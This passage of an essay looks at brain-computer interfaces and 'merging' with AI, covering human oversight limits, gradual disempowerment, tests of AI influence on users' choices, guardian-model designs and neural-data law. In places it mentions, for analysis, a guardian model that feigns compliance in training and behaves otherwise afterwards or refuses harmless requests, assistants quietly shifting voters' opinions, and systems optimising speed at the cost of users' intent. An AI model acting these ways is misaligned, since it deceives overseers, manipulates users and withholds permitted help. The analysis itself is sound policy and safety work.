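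In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar objection about sending information into the brain. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. More data would not make people think much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that make sense of it, which make up most of the brain. A device that could do the work of those parts would itself be a human-level AI, and it would not need to be implanted in anyone.

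Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that these estimates come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they do not rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. Extra electrodes bring large gains at first because the decoder makes fewer mistakes. But they also pick up half-formed words and actions the user has decided against, so she has to confirm which of these she means. Beyond some point, speed is limited by how quickly she can form and approve an intention.

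Matt Angle of Paradromics largely accepts that people make decisions slowly, but he defends bandwidth on other grounds in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. An implant needs detailed recordings to find a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Bandwidth also matters for sensory experience. Someone who has lost their sight wants to see their children's faces, and would not be satisfied with a description. These are good reasons to build better implants, but they do not suggest that such implants would help people keep up with AI.

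When Wait But Why asked Musk about the remaining gap between human and machine thinking, he said more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That would be a good answer if the gap were stable, but Musk also wanted merged interfaces to arrive before AI got too far ahead. He expected people without disabilities to be using them in about 8 to 10 years. Nearly ten years later, only about a hundred people have implanted BCIs, almost all because of a medical condition, and Kurzweil's start-up, Subsense, is still experimenting on mice.

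### A thousand decisions an hour

Suppose a hospital manager and her AI together make 1,000 decisions an hour about beds, staff and supplies. She needs three minutes to examine one properly, with 150 seconds for reading and thinking and 30 seconds for typing her answer, so she can examine 20 an hour, or 2%. A perfect brain connection would save her the typing, which would let her examine 24 an hour, or 2.4%.

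| | Time per decision | Examined per hour | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types her answers | 180 seconds | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| A perfect connection sends them instantly | 150 seconds | 24 of 1,000 | 2.4% |
| The connection is perfect and the AI is ten times faster | 150 seconds | 24 of 10,000 | 0.24% |

If the manager insisted on approving every decision, she and her AI would make only 20 an hour, while a rival who let the AI run freely would make 1,000. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to put companies that keep strict human oversight at a disadvantage. The case for merging therefore relies on two meanings of "keeping pace". The manager and her AI together keep pace with other AI systems, but she would stay in control only if her own judgement kept pace too, which it does not.

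She can do better by choosing which decisions to examine. If she would object to 10 of the 1,000 decisions made each hour, checking 20 at random would turn up a bad one about every five hours. If the AI instead sent her the 20 it was least sure about, and these included 8 of the 10 bad ones, she would catch 8 an hour. But she would then depend on the AI to decide what she saw, and would miss any mistake it was confident about.

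Bashkansky's picture of an ordinary morning in 2027 has the same difficulty. She wears a headband while looking over some work, and every ten seconds a model turns her thoughts into instructions for an AI. That makes 360 batches an hour. If only one in six led to a task that took a minute to check, checking would take the whole hour. While making coffee, she briefly thinks of a lunch meeting, and the AI decides to update a chart for it. She describes this as having a "human-in-the-loop", but although her thought prompted the work, she never asked for it.

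A closer connection could also make the manager less inclined to check the AI's recommendations. Musk wants the AI to feel like part of the person, so that its answers feel like the person's own ideas. People examine a colleague's memo partly because someone else wrote it. If a bad recommendation felt like her own hunch, she might never think to put it among the 20.

### Is it enough to set the goals?

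Nobody expects the head of a large organisation to examine even 2% of its decisions. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional, early 2024) that AI would make everyone the equivalent of the chief executive of a vast organisation with expertise in every field. People's influence would then depend on the quality of their goals and much less on their technical skills.

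People can keep real control by setting an AI's goals, but giving an instruction is not enough. Suppose a hospital manager tells her AI that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours, and it meets the target by sending people home too early. She is still in control if she wrote the target herself, hears about the early discharges from nurses or from records the AI doesn't edit, and can reverse the policy before it does much harm. If the AI also proposes her targets, summarises the complaints and reports on its own success, her control is only nominal.

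The advocates' best reply is that a brain connection could help the AI understand her better, even if it did not make her any faster. Ball notes that people know many things they cannot put into words, and thinks an AI with enough brain data might state their wishes better than they can. If this cut the decisions she would object to from 10 an hour to 1, examining only 2% would be much less worrying.

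Merging with AI might preserve human influence, but current brain-computer interfaces mostly read attempted movements, and a signal that a user likes an idea would not show that she had decided to act on it. The same data could also teach an AI which decisions she would fail to question, so she would need some way to tell whether it had learned what she wanted or only what she would accept.

### Why institutions respond to people

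People don't need to keep pace with others to have influence. Pensioners can vote, and shareholders who understand little about a company can help replace its directors. But votes and shares give people influence only while institutions honour them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken institutions' reasons for doing so.

Gradual disempowerment is a process in which companies and governments hand tasks to AI one at a time, because AI does them better or more cheaply, until people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state. It can happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying an instruction.

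People influence institutions deliberately, through elections, strikes and boycotts. They also have influence because institutions need them. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and most governments depend on taxes from people who work. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

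Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They can pay for loyalty without taxing most people, and they are often less responsive to the public. Kulveit and colleagues think a government that lived on taxes from AI companies could become similar. It might still pay everyone a comfortable income, but people would then depend on a state that needed them much less.

This mechanism is plausible, but it does not always operate. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a healthy democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also criticizes their assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If a society stopped training engineers before AI could replace them, progress might stall, and the society would then need people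 again. That would delay disempowerment only until AI could do the engineers' work.

### Would institutions need merged people?

Merging would restore people's bargaining power if the human part contributed something that institutions could not get from AI alone. Suppose a merged accountant produces 100 units of work an hour, while the AI alone produces 98. An employer who could rent the AI separately would have little reason to pay her for more than the extra 2. If she owned the AI and sold its work as her own, official statistics might record all 100 units as human labour and greatly overstate how much the economy still needed people.

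Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, to detect disempowerment as it happens. Merging would make that harder. If an accountant merged with an AI, for example, someone would have to work out how much of the output came from her and how much from the AI. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between AI that strengthens people and AI that displaces them as an open research question. One practical test would be to have the AI work without the person for a week and check whether anything got worse.

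Any advantage from merging might be temporary, as the advantage of human-computer teams was in chess. For some years, a competent player working with a chess program could beat both grandmasters and more powerful computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. People may keep a role for longer in other work, especially where customers want to deal with a person or someone has to take responsibility for a mistake.

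The case for merging is much stronger for people who have lost an ability that others still have. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, was paralysed from the neck down in 2016 and operated a screen with a stick in his mouth. "I just draw in resources," he told Ashlee Vance, "and give nothing out." In *The Merge*, Vance describes Arbaugh's hope that taking part in the research would give him renewed purpose. An implant that lets him work or campaign gives him more influence than he had before. It narrows the gap between him and other people, which is a much smaller task than closing the gap between people and AI.

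### People who do not merge

At most, the argument for merging shows that merging preserves the influence of those who merge. If people who cannot keep pace with AI lose influence, so would anyone who refused to merge or could not have the operation, and they would lose it to merged people as well as to AI. Musk said that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, but that would still leave out those who refused.

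If some people merged with AI, others would feel pressure to do the same. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for a job, and one gains the best chance by buying a headset that makes her work faster. If the other nine buy one too, each is back to a one-in-ten chance, but all ten have paid for a headset and depend on the company that makes it. MacInnes and colleagues, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describe the same pattern among competing states, where "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

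Ball would leave the decision to individuals, and he is sceptical of early regulation because it tends to reduce people's options. Yet he writes in Hyperdimensional that his greatest worry is whether people could opt out at all, and he doubts that markets alone would let them. He is right to worry, because even without a ban on unmerged workers, refusal would become impractical if employers, banks and schools assumed that everyone has the device, as many already assume that everyone has a smartphone. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

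Giving everyone a device would not give them equal influence. One person might afford an AI that runs a thousand assistants, while another could afford only ten. Elections limit this inequality by giving each person one vote, but nothing similar limits how many assistants someone can use to lobby a government, bring lawsuits or flood a public consultation with comments.

### A million voters with the same assistant

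The billions of merged people Musk describes would spread power widely only if they could act independently of one another. But they might all depend on the same few companies for their devices and AI models. OpenAI, for example, has already invested in Merge Labs and plans to help it develop AI models.

A shared supplier matters because a common influence adds up across people, while independent influences partly cancel out. Suppose AI assistants change the votes of 10,000 people in an electorate of a million. If each person is equally likely to move in either direction, the net shift will typically be about 100 voters, because random changes like these usually leave a difference of about the square root of the number of people. If one update pushes them all the same way, the net shift is 10,000. Each person's choice changes by the same amount in both cases, so nobody could tell which had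 happened by examining their own choice.

A company that trains its assistant to be agreeable could accidentally make a million people slightly more favourable to whoever is in power. Outsiders could also interfere. Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk for Wait But Why, worried that a hacker could use a brain interface to change someone's vote without the person knowing. No existing device can do that, but the autocomplete experiments show that software can already shift opinions without most users noticing.

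Elections let voters remove a government whose policies they dislike. If the AI assistants that helped design a policy also made voters like it, the election would measure voters' approval without testing the policy. Consent would be especially doubtful in a vote on whether to regulate the assistants' supplier, because many voters would have heard the arguments through its product.

Parents, churches and newspapers have always helped shape people's preferences, and elections are still worth holding. Voters usually hear from several sources that disagree, and they can compare what they were told with what happens to them. Voters who had merged with AI could do the same if their assistants came from rival suppliers and they could still get news without them. The danger to human influence is greatest when one supplier shapes people's preferences and also provides the information for judging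 them and the means of expressing them.

### Control by the state, or power for everyone

Governments could also want to use these devices. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials would not refuse orders out of personal conviction or build up their own power, and that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they start. Most of this requires only cameras, phones and software, but a brain device could extend surveillance to the people a state still employs. EEG headbands already monitor tiredness in workers who use heavy machinery. A government could require its soldiers to wear something similar and treat certain signals as signs of disloyalty.

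Such readings would be unreliable with current technology, but they could still frighten people. In Villa and colleagues' card game, few players dismissed the brain-reading AI, although it was fictitious. An officer who believed that a headset could detect his doubts might stop letting himself have them. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an MIT essay that is hopeful about medical uses, warns that people could "forfeit sovereignty over the mind" if developers are careless.

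Musk proposes preventing concentrated power by giving everyone the technology. "If everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great," he said, referring to Superman's home, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. Broad access could help. With an expert AI, a tenant could challenge a landlord's lawyers, and a small town could check a mining company's claims about local water. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and work fast enough to compete.

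The Krypton argument assumes that people could defend themselves about as easily as others could attack them. That may be true of lawsuits, but it isn't true of every kind of attack. If a billion people could each design a dangerous virus, one of them could do enormous harm even if the rest meant well.

Broad access to AI also does not require anyone to merge with it. The tenant needs an AI that is competent, affordable and acts in her interest, and she could use it on a phone. Implanting it would not make it more likely to act in her interest. If the landlord's company also supplied the AI, she would be safer using it on a phone, which she could put down while she asked somebody else for advice.

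## What tests, designs and laws could protect a person's own choices?

A person can do a rough test of an AI's influence by putting the phone down and asking somebody else, which shows what they would choose without the AI. People need tests like this because their own sense of what they chose is unreliable. Johansson and Hall's participants defended photographs they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and Bertoni's participants took credit for hand movements that a timer controlled.

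### Tests that do not rely on how a choice feels

The most direct test holds the brain signal constant and varies the assistance. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) suggests comparing a decoder alone, a decoder with AI completion, and a decoder with AI completion that accounts for uncertainty. If all three receive the same signals, any difference in output comes from the assistance. For example, a laboratory might replay recordings of 1,000 attempted sentences with the language model on and then off. If 120 sentences came out differently, the model would have changed 12% of the sentences the user appeared to say.

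The replay might show that the model turned "love" into "like", but not which word the user meant, because the model could have been correcting the decoder's mistake. To find out, researchers would need some sentences whose wording they already knew, such as ones they had asked the user to copy. Replays also work poorly for movement. A user who sees the cursor drift will correct it, so a recording made with assistance includes reactions to that assistance. For a cursor or robotic arm, researchers would have to repeat the task live and switch the assistance on at random.

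Another test is to withdraw the assistance and see whether the person's choices persist. If a man's shopping assistant steers him towards an expensive coffee and he goes back to his old brand without it, the assistant was probably sustaining the choice. If he keeps buying the expensive coffee, he may have liked it all along or the assistant may have changed his taste, and withdrawal can't show which. Withdrawal can also remove an ability as well as an influence. The paralysed man at UCLA still wanted to move a block when he couldn't do it without the copilot.

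Randomising the assistance from the start gives better evidence. An assistant could tilt a random half of its suggestions and present the other half neutrally. If the user accepted 60 of 100 tilted suggestions and 40 of 100 neutral ones, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A 5-point difference would need about 1,600 suggestions to reach even twice its standard error. Because the result is an average, Marta, the nurse with the job offer, could learn from it that her assistant influences her decisions, but not whether it changed that one. If the tilted suggestions had gradually changed her preferences, her responses to the neutral ones would be affected too, and the test would underestimate the influence.

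A log can at least show what the machine did. A speech implant could record its candidate sentences and their scores before and after the language model rescored them. A recommender system would need to record what it left out as well as what it showed. Nagarajan also wants researchers to report when a system acted by itself, asked for confirmation or returned control, because otherwise readers can't tell whether an improvement came from better assistance or better decoding.

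A log records how much the machine contributed, which can differ greatly from how much it influenced the user. Grok could write 90% of a reply that expressed exactly what Bradford Smith already thought, while one suggested word could change someone's mind. Logs of brain signals are also sensitive because they may contain sentences the user decided not to say.

Finally, users can look at the log and say whether they still endorse the result. This applies Christman's test, and it works best soon after the choice. A speech implant could display the sentences it produced with and without the language model and let users pick the one they meant. The sentences would be unlabelled, because labels might lead users to answer according to their opinion of AI. Their approval would still not prove that they were free of influence, because disclosure did not undo the shift in opinion in the autocomplete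 study.

Researchers could estimate how many substitutions a user misses by planting some, if she agreed beforehand and nobody else heard the planted sentences. If she corrected 30 real substitutions in 1,000 sentences and caught 60% of the planted ones, there were probably about 50 real substitutions, and she missed 20. This assumes that real and planted substitutions are equally easy to notice.

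| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal, different assistance | Changes the AI made to the output | Which version the user meant |
| Withdrawal | Choices that depend on continuing assistance | Lasting changes in what the user wants |
| Random tilting | An average influence that the user never noticed | Whether it changed a particular choice |
| Log | What the AI added, changed or left out | The effect on the user's thinking |
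| Endorsement after disclosure | Results the user rejects once they know the cause | Influence that also shaped the approval |
| Planted substitutions | How often the user misses a change | Changes subtler than the planted ones |

### When should the machine slow down?

Nagarajan's main concern is an AI that keeps adapting to its user and gets better at the wrong thing. A speech system might learn that a woman accepts common phrases quickly, offer her more of them, and count her quick acceptance as success. Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting, after the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data too closely. It has two conditions:

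ΔP(a) > 0 while ΔG(a) < 0

Here a is the changing assistance, P is short-term performance and G is a lasting goal that the researchers specified in advance. In an invented example, the woman's speed (P) rises over three months from 40 to 55 words a minute, while the share of sentences she identifies as what she meant (G) falls from 95% to 88%. P has risen and G has fallen, so both conditions hold.

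The assistance must also have changed in response to its user. Nagarajan classifies a system that assisted too strongly from the first day as over-assistance, a different fault. The decline must come from the assistance and not from a worse decoder, and replaying the same signals could help researchers check this. They need to choose the lasting goal beforehand because, if they looked at twenty outcomes afterwards, one would probably have got worse by chance.

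Nagarajan proposes a remedy called "Slow-Fast". A supervising program, the assistance gate, selects one of three modes based on the strength of the brain signal, the system's uncertainty, the stakes, the user's state (such as tiredness) and the goals that the user or a clinician has set. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mode | When the gate chooses it | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
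| Fast | Clear intent and low stakes | Completes the word or smooths the movement | Asking for the radio |
| Guarded | Moderate uncertainty | Shows its confidence, ranks alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation | "Love" or "like" in a message to family |
| Slow | High uncertainty or high stakes | Asks for explicit confirmation, declines to act or returns control | Agreeing to an operation |

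The slow mode could leave more of the effort to a stroke patient relearning a movement, because too much help may prevent learning. In a brain stimulator, it could wait for a doctor to approve a change.

The proposal is a framework with no experimental results, and it does not specify thresholds for switching between modes. Nagarajan suggests comparing it with fixed assistance and with assistance that only maximises performance. One prediction is that more help with an unclear signal will improve immediate performance but make users correct the inferred meaning more often, or feel less like the author.

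Taking the stakes into account is better than only limiting how often an AI intervenes. But the gate has to estimate the stakes, and it may rate a mild joke about a colleague as low-stakes when the joke could end a friendship. Also, if the gate measures confidence after applying the language prior, it will often choose the fast mode for a cliché even when the brain signal is weak. To prevent this, the designer would need to measure the strength of the brain signal separately.

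Nagarajan lists fatigue among the reasons for a system to ask for clarification or switch to a safer mode, but also values fast assistance because it reduces fatigue. Extra questions are most burdensome when a user is tired, and she may approve whatever appears. It might be better to postpone important decisions until she has rested.

### A duty of loyalty

A gate can decide when to ask the user, but it doesn't determine whose interests the system serves. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that developers should owe users a fiduciary duty, the kind of legal obligation that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client. Their reason is that users cannot check how a system interprets their brain activity, and it may act within milliseconds, so they have to trust it. The duty has three parts:

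- Loyalty: the developer must not put its own profit or anyone else's interests above the user's, and must disclose conflicts.
- Care: it must test and monitor the system and support the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- Confidentiality: it must expose as little brain data as possible and share it only with informed consent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose building these duties into a device with two models. A base model decodes the signals and proposes an action. A separate guardian model checks each action or data transfer against a written set of principles, and blocks or redirects any that break them. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated situations. Testers would then try to trick it, and outside reviewers would watch for gradual changes in how it applied the principles.

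The guardian would also stop the device from starting a movement before the person consciously intended it. The device could still use earlier brain activity to prepare a faster response. Under this rule, Nancy Smith's piano would not have played until she tried to press a key. The rule requires a decoder that can distinguish preparing to move from trying to move, and Aflalo and colleagues have so far tested such a decoder only on recorded data.

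Bhattacharjee and colleagues also drafted a clause for privacy laws. It would make any business that handled neural data a "Fiduciary Data Controller", which could not use the data against a consumer's best interests and would have to make its AI's important decisions explainable.

A big advantage of this approach is that, in a case like Marta's, a regulator would not have to prove what she would otherwise have done. If the clinic secretly paid the assistant's maker to tilt the job offer, the maker breached its duty of loyalty, whether or not the tilt changed her decision. If the tilt emerged in training without anyone choosing it, the maker may have breached its duty of care by failing to test for it.

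One objection is that somebody has to decide what her best interests are. A guardian that blocked an angry message for the sender's own good would be overriding her, even if it was designed to serve only her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest letting users overrule the AI. That seems right for most choices, although a company could then present a harmful default as something the user had been free to change.

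The guardian could also fail. It might learn to look compliant during training and behave differently afterwards, release data to someone posing as the user, or become so cautious that it refuses harmless requests. Its maker would be under pressure from investors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore want independent review boards and suggest placing neural data in a trust that the company doesn't control.

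Enforcing a company's duty to its implant users may be the hardest part. A user can't easily get a second decoder to check the first, the way a patient who distrusts her doctor can see another one. Without logs and independent tests, a company could break its duty for years before anyone noticed.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Existing laws mostly protect neural data, meaning recordings of nervous-system activity and, in some definitions, what companies infer from them. The recordings do need protection. Scientific American reports that the Neurorights Foundation examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024 and found that nearly all had complete control over the data users provided. But Farahany and Ienca object that laws about raw data neglect inferences. A company might combine someone's EEG readings with her browsing history, conclude that she is depressed,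 and sell that conclusion. Protecting her decisions would require more, because an assistant could use her data with her consent, share none of it and still steer her.

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect mental integrity, specifically brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought a consumer EEG headset from Emotiv and sued the company for keeping his recordings. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. It rejected the argument that research on the data didn't need his specific consent because the data had been anonymised. The amendment's wording is broad enough to protect a person's decisions as well, but this case was only about data.

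Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists five US states with neural data laws: Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont. Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Most of these laws add neural data to an existing list of sensitive information. In Connecticut, for example, companies generally need a consumer's express consent to process neural data unless the processing is reasonably necessary, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). They also need consent to sell it or use it for targeted advertising.

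State laws define neural data differently. *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) shows that Connecticut covers only measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while California and Montana also include the nerves in the rest of the body. Electrical signals that a wristband reads in the forearm would probably fall outside Connecticut's definition but might fall within California's. Montana excludes non-neural information derived from the downstream physical effects of neural activity, so a company that inferred stress from a person's pulse could escape a rule that applied to the same inference from an EEG.

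The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for regulating uses instead, partly to avoid obstructing basic research. That would also handle the pulse example better, since the harm to the person is the same whichever sensor the company used. But regulators would have to find out how companies use the data, which is harder to observe than its collection.

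State laws do even less about AI that acts on brain data. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation said in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not to regulate algorithms that might use it.

Vermont came closest to protecting a user's decisions. An earlier version of its bill, published by the Vermont General Assembly, would have barred manufacturers from letting a BCI "bypass the conscious decision making" of a user without specific written consent. Users would have had to consent to every category of action, and each violation could have cost up to $10,000. Under that version, Synchron would probably have needed specific consent before its implant could automatically correct a user's mistakes.

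The final version of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to freedom of thought and to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but includes no definitions, consent rules or penalties. An advisory council must recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

Congress has not passed a federal law on neural data. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025), lists shaping behaviour, emotions and decision-making among the uses that existing laws do not adequately address. The study would also cover other data that can be used to infer mental states. But the bill would not prohibit any of these uses, and PolicySoup's *S. 2925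 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

For now, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices only case by case, and it cannot directly regulate medical devices, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The privacy group EPIC says another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would override state privacy laws such as Delaware's.

International bodies have gone further, but only in recommendations. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025 (Debnath, 2026, *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*). It addresses data, inferences about mental states and manipulation, but it asks governments to act and does not bind them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since recommended that countries ban coercive neurotechnology in their justice systems, including brain-based lie detection and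 stimulation. His recommendations do not bind governments either (Inside BCI, 2026, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*).

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has a binding rule about decisions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
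2. These materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The rule covers distortion that is a system's effect as well as its objective, so a company may break it without meaning to harm anyone. Recital 29, a passage that guides interpretation of the rule, lists machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make such manipulation easier because they allow more control over what a person perceives. The recital also exempts lawful medical treatment, so the ban should not prevent properly supervised brain stimulation for depression.

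The ban would probably not help Marta, since everything her assistant told her was true. Even if a court decided that the hidden timing was manipulative, she would have to show that it had changed her decision, which she probably could not do. She also likes the job, so she would struggle to show significant harm. The ban would better fit an assistant that had learned to recognise when its user was exhausted and used those moments to sell her loans she could not repay.

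The requirement of harm keeps the law from prohibiting ordinary advertising, but it also leaves out an assistant that slightly shifts the views of a million voters without significantly harming any one of them. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, argues that policy has to cover the whole system of devices, models and companies, as well as individuals' data. Policy would then at least take account of the company that supplies the assistant to all those voters.

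| Law or proposal | Force | Neural data | Inferences | The decision itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling | Binding | Protected | Unsettled | Protected in principle |
| State laws on neural data, except Vermont's | Binding | Protected, under varying definitions | Mostly neglected | Not protected |
| Vermont's Act | Recognises rights, without penalties | In principle | Not mentioned | In principle |
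| MIND Act | Proposed | Study only | Study only | Study only |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Advice to governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on manipulation | Binding | Not its subject | Not its subject | Protected against significant harm |

### Are new rights needed?

Some scholars think these gaps call for new human rights, known as neurorights. In 2017 Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues made a similar proposal the same year. The European Institute of Bioethics wants the EU to consider adding neurorights and "identity integrity" to its fundamental rights.

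Opponents of new rights reply that people already have the rights they need. International law protects freedom of thought absolutely, so a government cannot restrict it for public safety, as it can freedom of speech. The rights to privacy and bodily integrity cover much of the rest. Opponents also worry that adding new rights would imply that the old ones don't cover the brain, and that a longer list would make each right easier to ignore.

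Those who see no need for new rights seem to be winning. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* cites several official bodies that see no evident need for them, and notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new rights from its website. TechEthos (2023), a policy brief for the EU, took a middle position and recommended that lawmakers define neurorights within the existing framework.

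Marta would gain more from a specific rule, such as one that made the company disclose payments and keep a log, than from a new constitutional right. Human rights mainly bind governments, but a company would be steering her. The case for new rights is strongest where existing ones are vague, as freedom of thought is. Courts have rarely had to decide what would violate it, because until recently people had little ability to interfere with thoughts directly. But a new right to mental integrity would be just as vague until somebody explained how manipulation differs from persuasion, which philosophers have not agreed on.

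### Who answers for a joint act?

Nagarajan observes that when an AI mostly controls the path of a robotic arm, the task score can improve while the user's responsibility becomes unclear. Courts have had few such cases, so they would have to start from ordinary legal rules.

Criminal law generally requires a voluntary act and, for serious offences, a guilty state of mind. If a robotic arm hit someone because the decoder acted on early brain activity before the user had decided to move, the user did not act voluntarily. The case would be different if she knew the arm often did this and used it in a crowd anyway, because she could have prevented the injury by choosing differently earlier. The same reasoning applies to the man who had his stimulator turned back on even though he knew it made him manic, although living in a hospital limited the damage he could do.

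Under contract law, an offer usually means what the other side could reasonably understand it to mean. If a man tries to offer fifteen dollars and his implant says "fifty", a seller with no reason to suspect a mistake might be entitled to hold him to fifty. The implant's maker should then bear the loss if a better design would have shown him the figure first. The EU's revised liability rules should make claims against makers easier, because they treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. They apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

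A reasonable principle is that users are responsible for what they could see and stop, and makers are responsible for the rest. Bradford Smith is responsible for replies that he had a chance to read and reject. A woman whose implant speaks before she can check the sentence is less responsible for its wording, although she may have to correct it once she hears it. The principle also gives companies a reason to let users check, provided the check is real. A company that asked for confirmation 200 times a day could not fairly blame a user for approving a request without reading it.

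Determining whether the user or the AI made a choice would require a log, because people's accounts are biased. Tajima's participants, for example, felt more responsible for right answers than for wrong ones. But a log detailed enough to show that the AI chose a word might also reveal an insult the user considered and suppressed. Guterres's report warns that authorities may use data from consumer devices as evidence. It would be safer for the user to hold the log and disclose only the disputed part, though she could then withhold evidence against her.

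The opposite risk is that people will stop believing anything a disabled person says through a machine. Relatives who disliked a paralysed man's will could claim that the AI had written it. Such doubts should be taken seriously, because in facilitated communication the messages came from the helpers. But if every sentence were open to this challenge, the man would lose much of what the implant gave him. Courts could presume that ordinary statements are his and test only the most serious ones. For a will, they could ask him to express the same wishes on different days and in different words, with AI completion switched off.
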